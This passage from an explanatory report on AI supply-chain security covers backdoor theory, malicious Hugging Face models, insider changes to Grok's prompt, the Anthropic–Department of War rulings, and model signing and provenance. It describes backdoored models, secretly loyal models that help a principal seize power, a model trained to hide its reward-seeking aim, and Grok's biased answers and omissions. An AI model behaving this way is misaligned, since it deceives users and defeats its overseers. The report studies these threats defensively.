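Researchers have since extended the theory to more realistic models, but each extension has important restrictions. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) covers commonly used types of trained image classifiers. The attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on a standard set of images and lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The proof compares the backdoored model with a clean copy whose weights contain random noise, not with the original release. An operator who had the original's hash could therefore tell that the file had changed, but not whether the change was malicious.

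Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger form of undetectability for some deep networks. The clean and backdoored models are so similar statistically that even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish them. The proof requires a first layer of fixed random numbers that compresses the input, and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same, which is a narrower power than taking over an agent.

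*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models and hides the backdoor with a cryptographic technique that makes a program's workings unreadable. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical, and note that even models without a backdoor must contain such unreadable parts. A fourth extension, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), tests a method for modern image models but describes its claim of undetectability as conjectural. A full proof would probably require a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed, which nobody has.

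No proof therefore covers the language models that developers release. The theory gives operators good reason not to treat a clean scan as proof of a clean model, but it does not show that scanning released models is useless.

### Backdoors outside the laboratory

Matsuoka reviewed the public evidence up to August 5, 2026, looking for a complete attack in which a dormant rule reaches many agents, a trigger activates it, and the agents cause widespread destruction. Researchers had demonstrated each component, and some had appeared in real incidents, but no public case combined them all. Matsuoka also found no confirmed case of a learned backdoor in the weights of a released model. Matsuoka does not treat evidence for the separate steps as evidence for the whole attack, because a step that works in one experiment may fail when combined with others.

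More recent discoveries come closer. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26, 2026, which found five malicious models from two publishers. One publisher's models had altered chat templates. When a user's message contained a trigger phrase, the template added a false instruction for any agent with shell access to download and run a script.

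The other publisher carried out a malicious model update. Two models initially contained a hidden Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, but nothing started it. On November 26, the publisher changed the chat templates to make the models ask users to run a command that started the program. Neither attack used the weights. Both fit Matsuoka's general idea of a dormant condition, but the condition was in a readable template or depended on a later update.

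The five models had 2,428 downloads. Düzgün acknowledges that this figure does not count people, although the title refers to victims, and the number of people harmed is unknown. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five models by November 29. On that day, an identical copy of one file was still available from Ollama, another source of downloadable models, where it showed 173 downloads.

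Also in November, JFrog found fake models on Hugging Face whose files contained a credential stealer, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). That attack used ordinary code too, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

The absence of a known backdoor in a model's weights is weak evidence that none exists. Düzgün's scan would have missed a behaviour learned in training, because it looked for altered templates and hidden data in model files. A better reason to think such attacks are rare is that criminals can get what they want with a malicious script or an edited template, without training a model.

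## What if the harmful change comes from the vendor or an insider?

The attackers described so far had to steal a publishing token, take over an abandoned name or attract users to a plugin. An employee of the vendor may not need to do any of this. They already have an account that can change the product, and the vendor's own build system will sign and publish the result. Origin checks will pass because the release does come from the vendor.

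An employee who acts alone is working against the company, so the company has reason to set up and enforce controls. Those controls are much weaker if the company's leaders order the harmful change, either on their own or because a government forces them to, because the leaders can tell staff to approve it.

### The change to Grok's system prompt

The clearest public example of a change made by an insider comes from xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. Grok then began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects, such as baseball. xAI said the next day that the change, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, had violated company policy.

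xAI already required code review for changes to the prompt. It said that the change had circumvented this review, but did not explain how or name the person responsible. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the person had special privileges, misled a colleague or edited the prompt by a route that the review didn't cover.

The company said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

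This was the second such change in three months. In February 2025, users who asked Grok to show its instructions found one to ignore sources that accused Donald Trump or xAI's owner, Elon Musk, of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone. That change was harder to spot in Grok's answers, because users are less likely to notice a missing source than a sudden remark about South Africa.

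Grok could only write replies, but a similar line in a coding agent's system prompt would affect an agent that can run commands on every customer's machines.

### Secret loyalties

Anyone at the vendor who reads a system prompt can see a harmful line in it, but training could hide a similar instruction in a model's weights. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought warn of "secret loyalties". A model with a secret loyalty appears to serve its users while advancing the interests of a hidden principal, such as the vendor's chief executive or a foreign state. Unlike an ordinary backdoor, which performs a fixed action when its trigger appears, a secretly loyal model could decide for itself when and how to help its principal.

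Davidson and colleagues describe a route by which such a model could help someone seize power:

1. A few people with high-level access at an AI company train the loyalty into a model.
2. The model helps to develop its successors and passes the loyalty on to them.
3. Governments, armed forces and companies adopt the models, which perform well and pass the usual tests.
4. When the principal tries to take power, models in many institutions help at the same time.

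A traditional coup needs many people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or reveal the plot. Davidson and colleagues argue that a leader would need far fewer accomplices once AI systems do most of the research and much of the government work.

#### What experiments show

Researchers have tested parts of this route. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from the automated graders used in training, even where this made its answers worse for users, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three with access to the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not.

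*Subliminal Learning* (2025) provides some support for the second step. Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers, which contained no visible reference to owls. They then trained another copy of the original model on the numbers, and it chose owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. But the effect generally disappeared when the two models had different starting weights, so a loyalty might not pass this way to a successor the company trained from scratch.

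Haryati and Zychlinski's 2026 adapter suggests that one person can plant a harmful behaviour, but their model always ran the same command. None of these three experiments produced a model that served a particular person across many situations by making its own plans.

#### Doubts about the threat

Training a model to have a flexible loyalty is probably much harder than training it to respond to a single command. The model would have to recognise opportunities that its trainers had not foreseen, stay useful the rest of the time and still hide the loyalty after later training. Even one obvious slip among millions of conversations could expose it. The people responsible would also have to hide the training data and computing jobs from their colleagues, and discovery could ruin the company.

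These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could do this reliably today, but they apply less to a narrow loyalty. A model doesn't need to plan in order to quietly recommend its vendor's products or leave out criticism of the vendor's owner. Grok's February prompt caused the second kind of omission with plain-text instructions.

### The dispute over Anthropic and the US military

In 2026, two US courts considered how much a customer should worry about a vendor's power over the model it supplies. The customer was the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself. Since March 2025, it had used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic's Claude models for national security work. The terms of use prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department demanded the right to "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to drop the prohibitions.

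On February 27, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He issued the formal decision on March 3 under two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

#### What Anthropic can do to a deployed model

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the technical dispute in detail. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in a memo that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned of hidden biases and backdoors in a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

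Anthropic replied that once the department or its contractor has deployed a model, the weights do not change and Anthropic cannot alter the model, shut it down or see the department's prompts. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The government offered no evidence against this account.

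The government then changed its argument. On March 17, Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates. The government's later briefs focused on the possibility that Anthropic would supply a "poisoned" new version.

The evidence supports Anthropic's position on the deployed model, but the next version could still contain a backdoor that the department's tests miss. The same is true of any vendor's model, and the government conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's case against Anthropic in particular therefore depended on whether it could trust the company.

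#### Two rulings under two laws

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on all but one of its main claims. Lin found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would secretly sabotage its models, and concluded that the government was punishing the company for publicly criticising it. Lin also noted that Hegseth had threatened, days before the designation, to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude, and that Michael emailed Anthropic the day after the formal decision to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

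In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. Thayer also filed a brief supporting the government in the second case.

That case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled 2–1 for the government on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. The California order describes one incident, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked to fix the problem.

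Katsas also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation, which had left the department unsure that Claude would work when needed. According to the California order, the dispute began when an Anthropic executive questioned that use. Before the designation, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department that the company had no objection.

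Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the department cannot use systems that "remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). In other words, the department could keep a fixed version for a while but would eventually need a new one from Anthropic.

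The two courts reached different results partly because the laws define a supply-chain risk differently:

| | California court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
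| Is a hostile motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To retaliate for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

The appeals majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the definition under the narrower law, but the courts disagreed about why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing government work, and that the department acted only when contract talks failed. Lin saw the timing as evidence of retaliation, because the designation came a day after Amodei publicly refused the terms.

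#### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

The majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, whatever the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed, arguing that the word's place beside "sabotage" limits it to deliberately subversive acts carried out by deception. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), Henderson warned that under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the department considers unreasonable becomes a supply-chain risk. CCIA, a technology industry association, supported Anthropic in the case.

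The majority's definition covers both restrictions a vendor announces and backdoors it hides. Either could make a model fail when the customer needs it, but the customer can read about an announced restriction and test for it before relying on the model.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the exclusion remains in force.

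### Does a model's country of origin matter?

Matsuoka argues that a developer's country is not evidence of a backdoor, although governments and companies often judge a model by it. Many people besides the developer can add a backdoor, including someone who fine-tunes or compresses the model, maintains a plugin or breaks into the service that distributes it. A public registry may hold dozens of versions of one model from different sources, so an operator has to assess the exact files and how the agent uses them. Matsuoka acknowledges that the original developer has unusually broad power to plant a backdoor, because it controls the training, the testing and the records of both.

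The main reason to still consider a developer's origin is that a government may have the power to order a backdoor. Tests cannot rule out a backdoor, so an operator also has to judge who could order one and whether the developer could refuse. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, requires organisations to support state intelligence work. Suppose an operator believes one developer is ten times as likely as another to plant a backdoor, and a test would catch half of all backdoors. If both developers' models pass, the first model is still about ten times as likely as the second to contain a backdoor.

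A sound basis for the "ten times" figure is hard to find. Governments other than China's can also put pressure on developers. Hegseth threatened to use a US law, the Defense Production Act, to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions.

Unusual behaviour can also have an innocent explanation. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time in ordinary tests, and 27% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that the flaws could be an accidental result of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had planted a backdoor.

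Matsuoka is right that origin proves nothing about a particular file. An operator can still reasonably consider origin when deciding how much access to give an agent, especially if the developer hosts the model and can change it at any time.

### Controls on insiders and vendors

#### Two-person approval

If every change needs approval from a second person, a lone insider has to deceive or recruit someone. Suppose 50 employees can release changes, and each independently has a 1% chance of being willing to commit sabotage. The chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. The chance that at least two are willing is about 9%, and they would still have to find each other.

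The two-person rule has to cover prompts, remote settings and training data as well as code, and no single account should be able to switch it off. xAI's review failed because someone could get around it. LiteLLM's two-person rule failed in October 2026 because one attacker controlled two engineers' accounts. The calculation also assumes that employees decide independently, which they don't when a manager tells both of them to approve. Even then, a second person knows about the change and might object or report it.

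#### Published prompts and change logs

Publishing prompts lets outsiders look for suspicious changes, and a public log makes it harder for the vendor to deny those changes later. But customers of a hosted model can't confirm that the vendor is using the published prompt, and other software may add text to it.

A later failure at xAI shows the second problem. In July 2025, two months after the company announced its new controls, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the chatbot, which had added old instructions and was active for 16 hours. The update was apparently a mistake, not sabotage, but the new controls did not stop it. An investigator would need a log that records the complete input to the model, including anything the surrounding code adds.

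#### Versions that the customer controls

The arrangement Anthropic described for Claude Gov prevents the vendor from changing a model while the customer is using it. It also lets the customer compare a new version with the old one and decide when to accept it. It does not remove anything the vendor trained into the model before delivery, and the customer still depends on the vendor for improvements.

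Few customers can get such an arrangement for a leading model. For Claude, the example company has only Anthropic's promise not to change the model behind a given model ID. The company could ask to have that promise written into its contract. It would then have a legal claim if Anthropic broke the promise, but it would still have no way to detect the change.

#### Outside audits

An outside audit is the only one of the four controls that could expose a change the vendor's managers had ordered, because the auditor doesn't take orders from them. The auditor needs more access than a customer has. In the experiment by Marks and colleagues, the only team that failed was the one that had to rely on the model's answers.

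An auditor who has the model's weights might still miss a well-hidden behaviour. The auditor may more easily find evidence of how it got there, such as an unexplained set of training data, a computing job that nobody approved or a gap in the access logs. The vendor keeps these records, so they are useful only if its leaders can't edit them before the auditor sees them. One solution is to send copies to the auditor automatically during training.

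## What does a signature on a model or release prove?

A valid signature proves that someone who controlled a particular key or account approved an exact set of bytes. It does not prove that this person had any right to the key, or that the model or program behaves safely. In October 2026, an attacker who controlled LiteLLM's release system used it to sign malware, and an insider with a genuine key could do the same. If the operator checks the signature and knows whose to expect, it can reveal that someone swapped or altered files after the publisher approved them.

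### How model signing works

Publishers have signed programs for decades, often as a single file. A model is a folder containing a tokenizer, a chat template, settings, and weights split across several large files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if a publisher signed each file separately, someone could combine genuine files from different releases.

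OpenSSF Model Signing, a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, covers the whole folder with one signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a process that amounts to six steps:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the folder.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, called the manifest.
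3. The publisher signs the manifest, so nobody can change an entry without invalidating the signature.
4. The publisher ships the manifest and signature together as a separate file, which leaves the model's own files unchanged.
5. Before loading the model, the operator's software checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected signer.
6. It computes the hashes of the files on disk again and compares them with the manifest. The model passes only if they all match.

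CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition, recommends checking a model's signature right after download and again just before loading. It also advises publishers to sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could otherwise change the weights before publication.

The check can add very little time. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) timed the download of 140 gigabytes, about the size of a model with 70 billion parameters. The download took 37 minutes, and computing the hash during the download added less than 0.1%. Computing it afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the computer had to read the whole file from disk again. The second check that CoSAI recommends would cause the same delay on that machine, unless the serving software computed the hash while loading the weights.

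### Keys, logins and the public log

Traditionally, a publisher signs every release with the same private key for years. Anyone who steals it can sign malicious releases until the publisher notices the theft and every operator stops trusting the key.

Sigstore, an open-source signing service, replaces the long-lived key with a login and a short-lived key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how this works for models. The publisher, or an automated training job, proves its identity through an account with a provider such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore then issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links this identity to a new key. The publisher's software signs the manifest and discards the key, so an attacker can't steal it later.

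This makes the account the main target. Anyone who can log in as the publisher, or run the publisher's training job, can sign as the publisher. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, published on December 3, 2026, reports a recent flaw that could have let an attacker with one stolen login token forge valid signatures indefinitely. Sigstore's maintainers fixed the flaw on November 22, the day Chainguard reported it, but programs that use Sigstore's libraries need the new versions.

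Sigstore also records each signature in a transparency log, a public list whose entries cannot be removed. The log entry helps show that the publisher signed while the certificate was still valid, which matters because operators usually check a signature long after those ten minutes. Publishers can also search the log for signatures in their name that they did not make. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises them to do so because the log does not block any signatures. A signature made with a stolen login will pass every check until somebody notices the entry.

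A public log does not ensure that every user gets exactly the same model, although Google, which helped to develop the signing software, argues that it does. A dishonest publisher could sign two versions and send one to a single customer. But both signatures would be in the log, so the publisher could not keep the second version entirely secret.

### A worked example

Suppose the invented company from the earlier sections downloads a model from Larkfield, an invented developer. The folder contains a weight file, a tokenizer, a chat template and a settings file. The company's server is set to load the model only if it has a valid signature from Larkfield's release account. The table shows what happens to the original folder and six variations.

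| What arrives | Is the signature on the manifest valid? | Is the signer Larkfield? | Do the files match the manifest? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original folder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
| The folder with one changed tokenizer entry | Yes | Yes | No, the tokenizer's hash differs | Rejected |
| The folder with an added loading script | Yes | Yes | No, the script is not on the list | Rejected |
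| An altered folder that the attacker has signed again | Yes | No | Yes | Rejected |
| A quantized copy with Larkfield's signature | Yes | Yes | No, the weights differ | Rejected |
| A quantized copy that its maker has signed | Yes | No | Yes | Rejected, unless the company also trusts the maker |
| A model with a backdoor, signed by Larkfield | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accepted |

Some of these rejections depend on the operator's settings. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.1.0 of the signing software introduced an option to ignore files not in the manifest. An operator might turn it on because other programs leave harmless files in the folder, but the added loading script would then pass verification too.

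The re-signed folder would pass any check that accepts every valid signature, since anyone can open an account and sign with it. An attacker who controls the storage can also delete the signature, so Kliukovkin argues that the software should refuse to start a model without one. An operator who uses some unsigned models can't apply this rule to every model and needs a list of those that should be signed.

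The software that checks signatures can also be wrong. Version 1.0 of Sigstore's command-line tool had a bug that made it report success even when a check had failed. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug.

### Why the signature doesn't carry over to a quantized copy

Many operators run a quantized copy of a model instead of the weights that the developer signed. The copy stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine, and a third party often makes it. The developer's signature doesn't match the copy, and the third party's signature shows only that the third party approved it. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that someone who inserts a backdoor during quantization can still give the result a valid signature.

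An operator could instead repeat the conversion from the signed weights and check that the result is identical. In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of GGUF files, a common format for quantized models. Of the 198 that contained weights, none recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion, although the source data was available for 148. The missing information was about the build, such as the compiler and its settings. These can slightly change how numbers are rounded, which can change the scale that the conversion selects as best for each small block of weights.

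The problem looks fixable. Liu and Tsai tested four repositories and could not reproduce any of the files in the most common quantized format from the published information alone. After they supplied two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight quantized files exactly on one type of processor and five of eight on another. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical results on every platform they tested, though it raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.06%.

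For now, an operator with enough computing power can download the signed original, then make and sign its own quantized copy. This protects against a dishonest converter, but not against anything harmful already in the original weights.

### Which earlier attacks would a signature have stopped?

A signature check would have stopped most of the model swaps described earlier. Someone who registers an abandoned Hugging Face name can't sign as the previous owner. Hadad's substitute model would have failed the check if Google's service had required the customer's signature. Divyanshu's altered tokenizers correspond to the second row of the table.

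A stolen publishing token lets an attacker upload a release to a registry, but not sign it as the project if the project signs with a separate identity. Users who check for that identity can detect the unauthorized release. Signatures made by the registry are much weaker. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, explains that they show only that a file matches what someone uploaded, which protects against tampered copies on other servers. A release uploaded with a stolen token, as Cline's was, gets the same registry signature as a genuine one.

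Signatures do not help when the publisher's own process approves the harmful files, as with the Amazon Q release or a model trained on poisoned data. Google's argument for model signing therefore begins with the assumption that the training systems are "trustworthy and not compromised".

Publishers can also sign statements about a model, such as its score on a safety test. CoSAI recommends this because a signature ties the statement to its author and to the exact files. This gives the operator someone to hold responsible if the statement turns out to be false, but it doesn't prove that the statement is true.

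A customer using a hosted model has no files to compare with a manifest. In an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif notes that signatures on stored files do not cover the answers a service produces, and proposes signing each answer together with the model version that produced it. The customer would still have to trust the vendor's systems to report the right version.

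### Old versions, hidden updates and stolen keys

A signature on an old version stays valid after the publisher releases a better one. Suppose Larkfield discovers a backdoor in version 3 of its model and releases a clean version 4. An attacker who controls the download server can keep offering version 3, and Larkfield's signature on it is still valid. This is a rollback attack if the operator already had version 4, and a freeze attack if the operator has version 3 and the attacker hides version 4. Kliukovkin adds that an attacker could substitute a different model from the same publisher, unless the check covers the model's name as well as the signer.

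The Update Framework, usually called TUF, is a design for software updates that addresses these attacks and the theft of signing keys. Work on it began in 2009, after its designers had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. It divides the authority to sign among four roles, each with its own keys:

| Role | What it signs | Where the keys are | What a thief could do with them |
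|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that clients should trust for each role | Offline | Replace all the other keys |
| Targets | The names, sizes and hashes of approved files | Offline | Approve a malicious file, though clients would not accept it until the next two roles had signed too |
| Snapshot | The current version numbers of the lists of approved files | Offline or online | Nothing without the timestamp key |
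| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest | Online | Hide new versions for a limited time |

An updater starts with the timestamp, which identifies the current snapshot. The snapshot gives the version number of the list of approved files, and the list gives the hash of each file. The updater rejects the update if any signature, version number, expiry date or hash is wrong.

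Version numbers prevent rollbacks. If the company's updater has already received version 40 of the list, it will reject version 39, even if the signature is valid.

Expiry dates limit how long a freeze can last. Suppose each timestamp is valid for one day. An attacker who keeps sending Monday's timestamp can hide new versions only until Tuesday, when the updater reports that it can no longer confirm it is up to date. *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes this as the end of the attack, even if the attacker controls the server. But an attacker who has also stolen the timestamp key can sign a new timestamp every day. The freeze then lasts until the snapshot expires, perhaps a week later, so the other roles' expiry dates matter too.

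Threshold signatures make a single stolen key less useful. A project can require, for example, signatures from three of five root keys, kept by different people in different places. If a thief gets one key, the other keyholders can sign a new list of keys that leaves it out. According to TUF's specification, safe recovery is "nearly impossible" if a thief gets three, because the thief may already have installed malware on users' machines.

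#### What TUF leaves open

TUF cannot secure the first installation, because the updater must already have the correct root keys. It also can't force a hostile network to deliver an update, although it ensures that the updater detects the failure. Implementations of TUF can also have bugs. Ubuntu's *CVE-2022-29173* (2022) describes a Go version that did not properly check for rollbacks, which TUF is designed to prevent.

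Frequent releases make TUF's rules hard to follow, because the rules forbid automated, online keys for any role that ultimately decides which files users install. If a harness had a new version almost every day, somebody would have to fetch an offline key almost every day. A vendor would be tempted to automate this step, but then an attacker who took over the release system could sign anything. The attacker who controlled LiteLLM's release system in October could not have completed a release alone if each release had required an offline key.

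#### Uptane's second repository

Carmakers have a related problem because each vehicle contains many small computers, and different vehicles need different combinations of updates. Signing the right combination for each vehicle on demand requires an online key, but keys need to be kept offline to protect them from theft.

Uptane, a version of TUF for vehicles, uses both offline and online keys. According to the Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017), an image repository uses offline keys to sign a list of all genuine updates. A second repository, the director, uses online keys to tell each vehicle which updates to install. A computer that performs the full check accepts an update only if the two repositories agree. An attacker who takes over the director can therefore send a vehicle the wrong genuine update, but not a malicious one.

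A main computer in the vehicle distributes updates to the others. *ASSURED* (2018) explains that the other computers check the files again in case an attacker has compromised the main one. Some lack the capacity for the full check, so Uptane's *Best practices* allows them to check only the director's list, which protects them less if someone steals the director's keys. Every computer also needs a reliable clock, because an attacker who can set the clock back can make expired information look current.

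An agent vendor that gives different customers different versions faces much the same choice as a carmaker. It could sign the list of approved versions with offline keys and use an online key only to assign those versions to customers.

#### Use for models and agents

No vendor appears to have announced that it distributes model weights through TUF or Uptane, although one could be doing so without announcing it. Sigstore uses TUF to distribute its own trusted keys, so an operator who checks a model signature through Sigstore may already depend on TUF indirectly. The company Thistle offers signed model updates for small devices, but its *Securing AI Models on Edge Devices* does not describe the system as TUF.

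Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe, a widely used program for running models on clusters of servers, check each download against an expected hash or signer. The check could also require a particular model name and version. In July 2026 the proposal was still under review, and protection against rollbacks to old versions was an open question. Until such a feature exists, an operator can block rollbacks by pinning the exact hash, but then has to change the hash by hand for every update.

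### Who signs, and who checks?

NVIDIA has gone furthest with signing among the large model publishers. Since March 2025, it has signed all its own models in NGC, its online catalogue, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The website shows a "Signed" badge, but users have to verify the signature themselves. NVIDIA's instructions tell them to download the certificate they need for this from the same service as the model. An attacker who controlled that service could replace the model, signature and certificate together, so a careful operator would save the certificate once and use that copy to check later releases.

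IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore, under an IBM email address that users must specify when they verify a signature. IBM calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change.

Kaggle and Hugging Face, which host models from many publishers, could have a greater effect by checking every upload. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (April 2025) wrote that users of these sites had no indication that an uploaded model matched what its developer had trained. Sigstore designed its software so that such sites could check signatures on upload and display the result, but this was still only a plan. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists Hugging Face's safeguards as scans for malware, unsafe pickle files and exposed secrets. These scans look for known dangers and do not establish who approved a file. Publishers don't have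 to wait for the sites, because they can upload the signature as a file alongside the model.

Signing is also uneven in other parts of an agent runtime. Anthropic signs the list of hashes for each Claude Code release, but Red Hat found no code signing in Claude Code's plugin marketplace. Even when a tool's author signs it, the harness has to check the tool again after each update. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) showed that seven agent frameworks ran a tool's updated code under its old permission without a new security check.

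No one seems to have published a count of how many models are signed, or of how many programs check signatures before loading a model. Publishers' announcements show only that signatures are available. Kliukovkin reports that checking a signature when a model is downloaded for use "remains manual", which suggests that few operators do it routinely.

Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers, has signed its official program images for years, and projects can add signed provenance, a record of where an image came from and how it was built. But according to Kubernetes' *One Signed Answer* (2026), few people check the provenance, because they would need to know who builds each image, which identity signs for it and which source it should come from. Model users have the same problem on a smaller scale. An operator has to check the signer against a certificate for NVIDIA's models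 and an email address for IBM's, and has to find out what to check for each publisher separately.

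## What do provenance records add, and where do they fail?

A signature identifies who approved a set of files, and a provenance record describes how they were made. It can expose a release uploaded with a stolen token, because the project's own build system never produced those files. It gives much less protection when an attacker gets inside the build system, as one did at the JavaScript project TanStack in May 2026.

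### What a build attestation contains

The main standard for software provenance is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa"), a set of guidelines that companies across the software industry agreed on. Its central document is the build attestation, a signed statement about one run of a build system. SLSA specifies these main contents:

- the hashes of the finished files
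- the identity of the build system
- the type of build and the settings that came from outside, usually a repository and a branch
- the exact source version and other components that went into the build, as far as the build system knows them
- optionally, the run's number and its start and finish times

The list of components may be incomplete even at the highest level. The attestation also doesn't directly record what the build exchanged with a cache, which mattered in the TanStack case.

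SLSA's *Build* guidelines define three levels of assurance:

| Level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Build Level 1 | A provenance record exists, possibly unsigned | Against mistakes; an attacker can easily forge the record |
| Build Level 2 | A hosted build system generates and signs the record | Against changes after the build |
| Build Level 3 | In addition, one run can't influence another, and build steps can't reach the signing key | Against changes during the build |

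### How an operator checks an attestation

An attestation protects an operator only if someone checks it. The verification part of SLSA's *Build* guidelines recommends that the operator's software do this in three steps. The software first checks the attestation's signature and confirms that the hash in the attestation matches the downloaded file. It then looks up the build system in the operator's list, which sets the highest SLSA level the operator trusts each system to meet. Finally, it compares the repository and build settings with the values the operator expects, and rejects any setting it does not recognise.

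Suppose the invented company uses a plugin for its issue tracker and accepts only releases that GitHub's hosted build system made from the main branch of the plugin's official repository. A file that a thief uploads from a laptop has no acceptable attestation, so the company's software rejects it. The software also rejects a release built from the thief's own copy of the repository. But if the plugin's author turns malicious and releases a harmful version in the usual way, that version passes every check. SLSA explicitly does not cover producers who publish malicious software on purpose.

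The company also has to find out what provenance to expect. It can accept the first version and raise an alert if a later one has different provenance, a method called trust on first use. The publisher can also announce the expected values, or the package's name can identify the repository, as in the Go programming language.

A policy like this could have caught some of the earlier attacks. Someone apparently uploaded the malicious agent-framework releases outside Microsoft's usual process. In October, the attacker pointed LiteLLM's release system at a malicious repository, and an accurate attestation would have identified that repository. In both cases, users would have needed to know the correct source and require it.

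### The TanStack attack

TanStack publishes widely used JavaScript components for building websites. One of them, react-router, has more than 12 million downloads a week, according to the security company Socket. TanStack used trusted publishing, which npm introduced in July 2025 to replace stored publishing tokens. The project tells npm which repository and release job may publish a package. When that job runs, GitHub issues it a short-lived identity token, which npm accepts as permission to publish, so the project has no long-lived npm token to steal. npm also creates a provenance attestation automatically.

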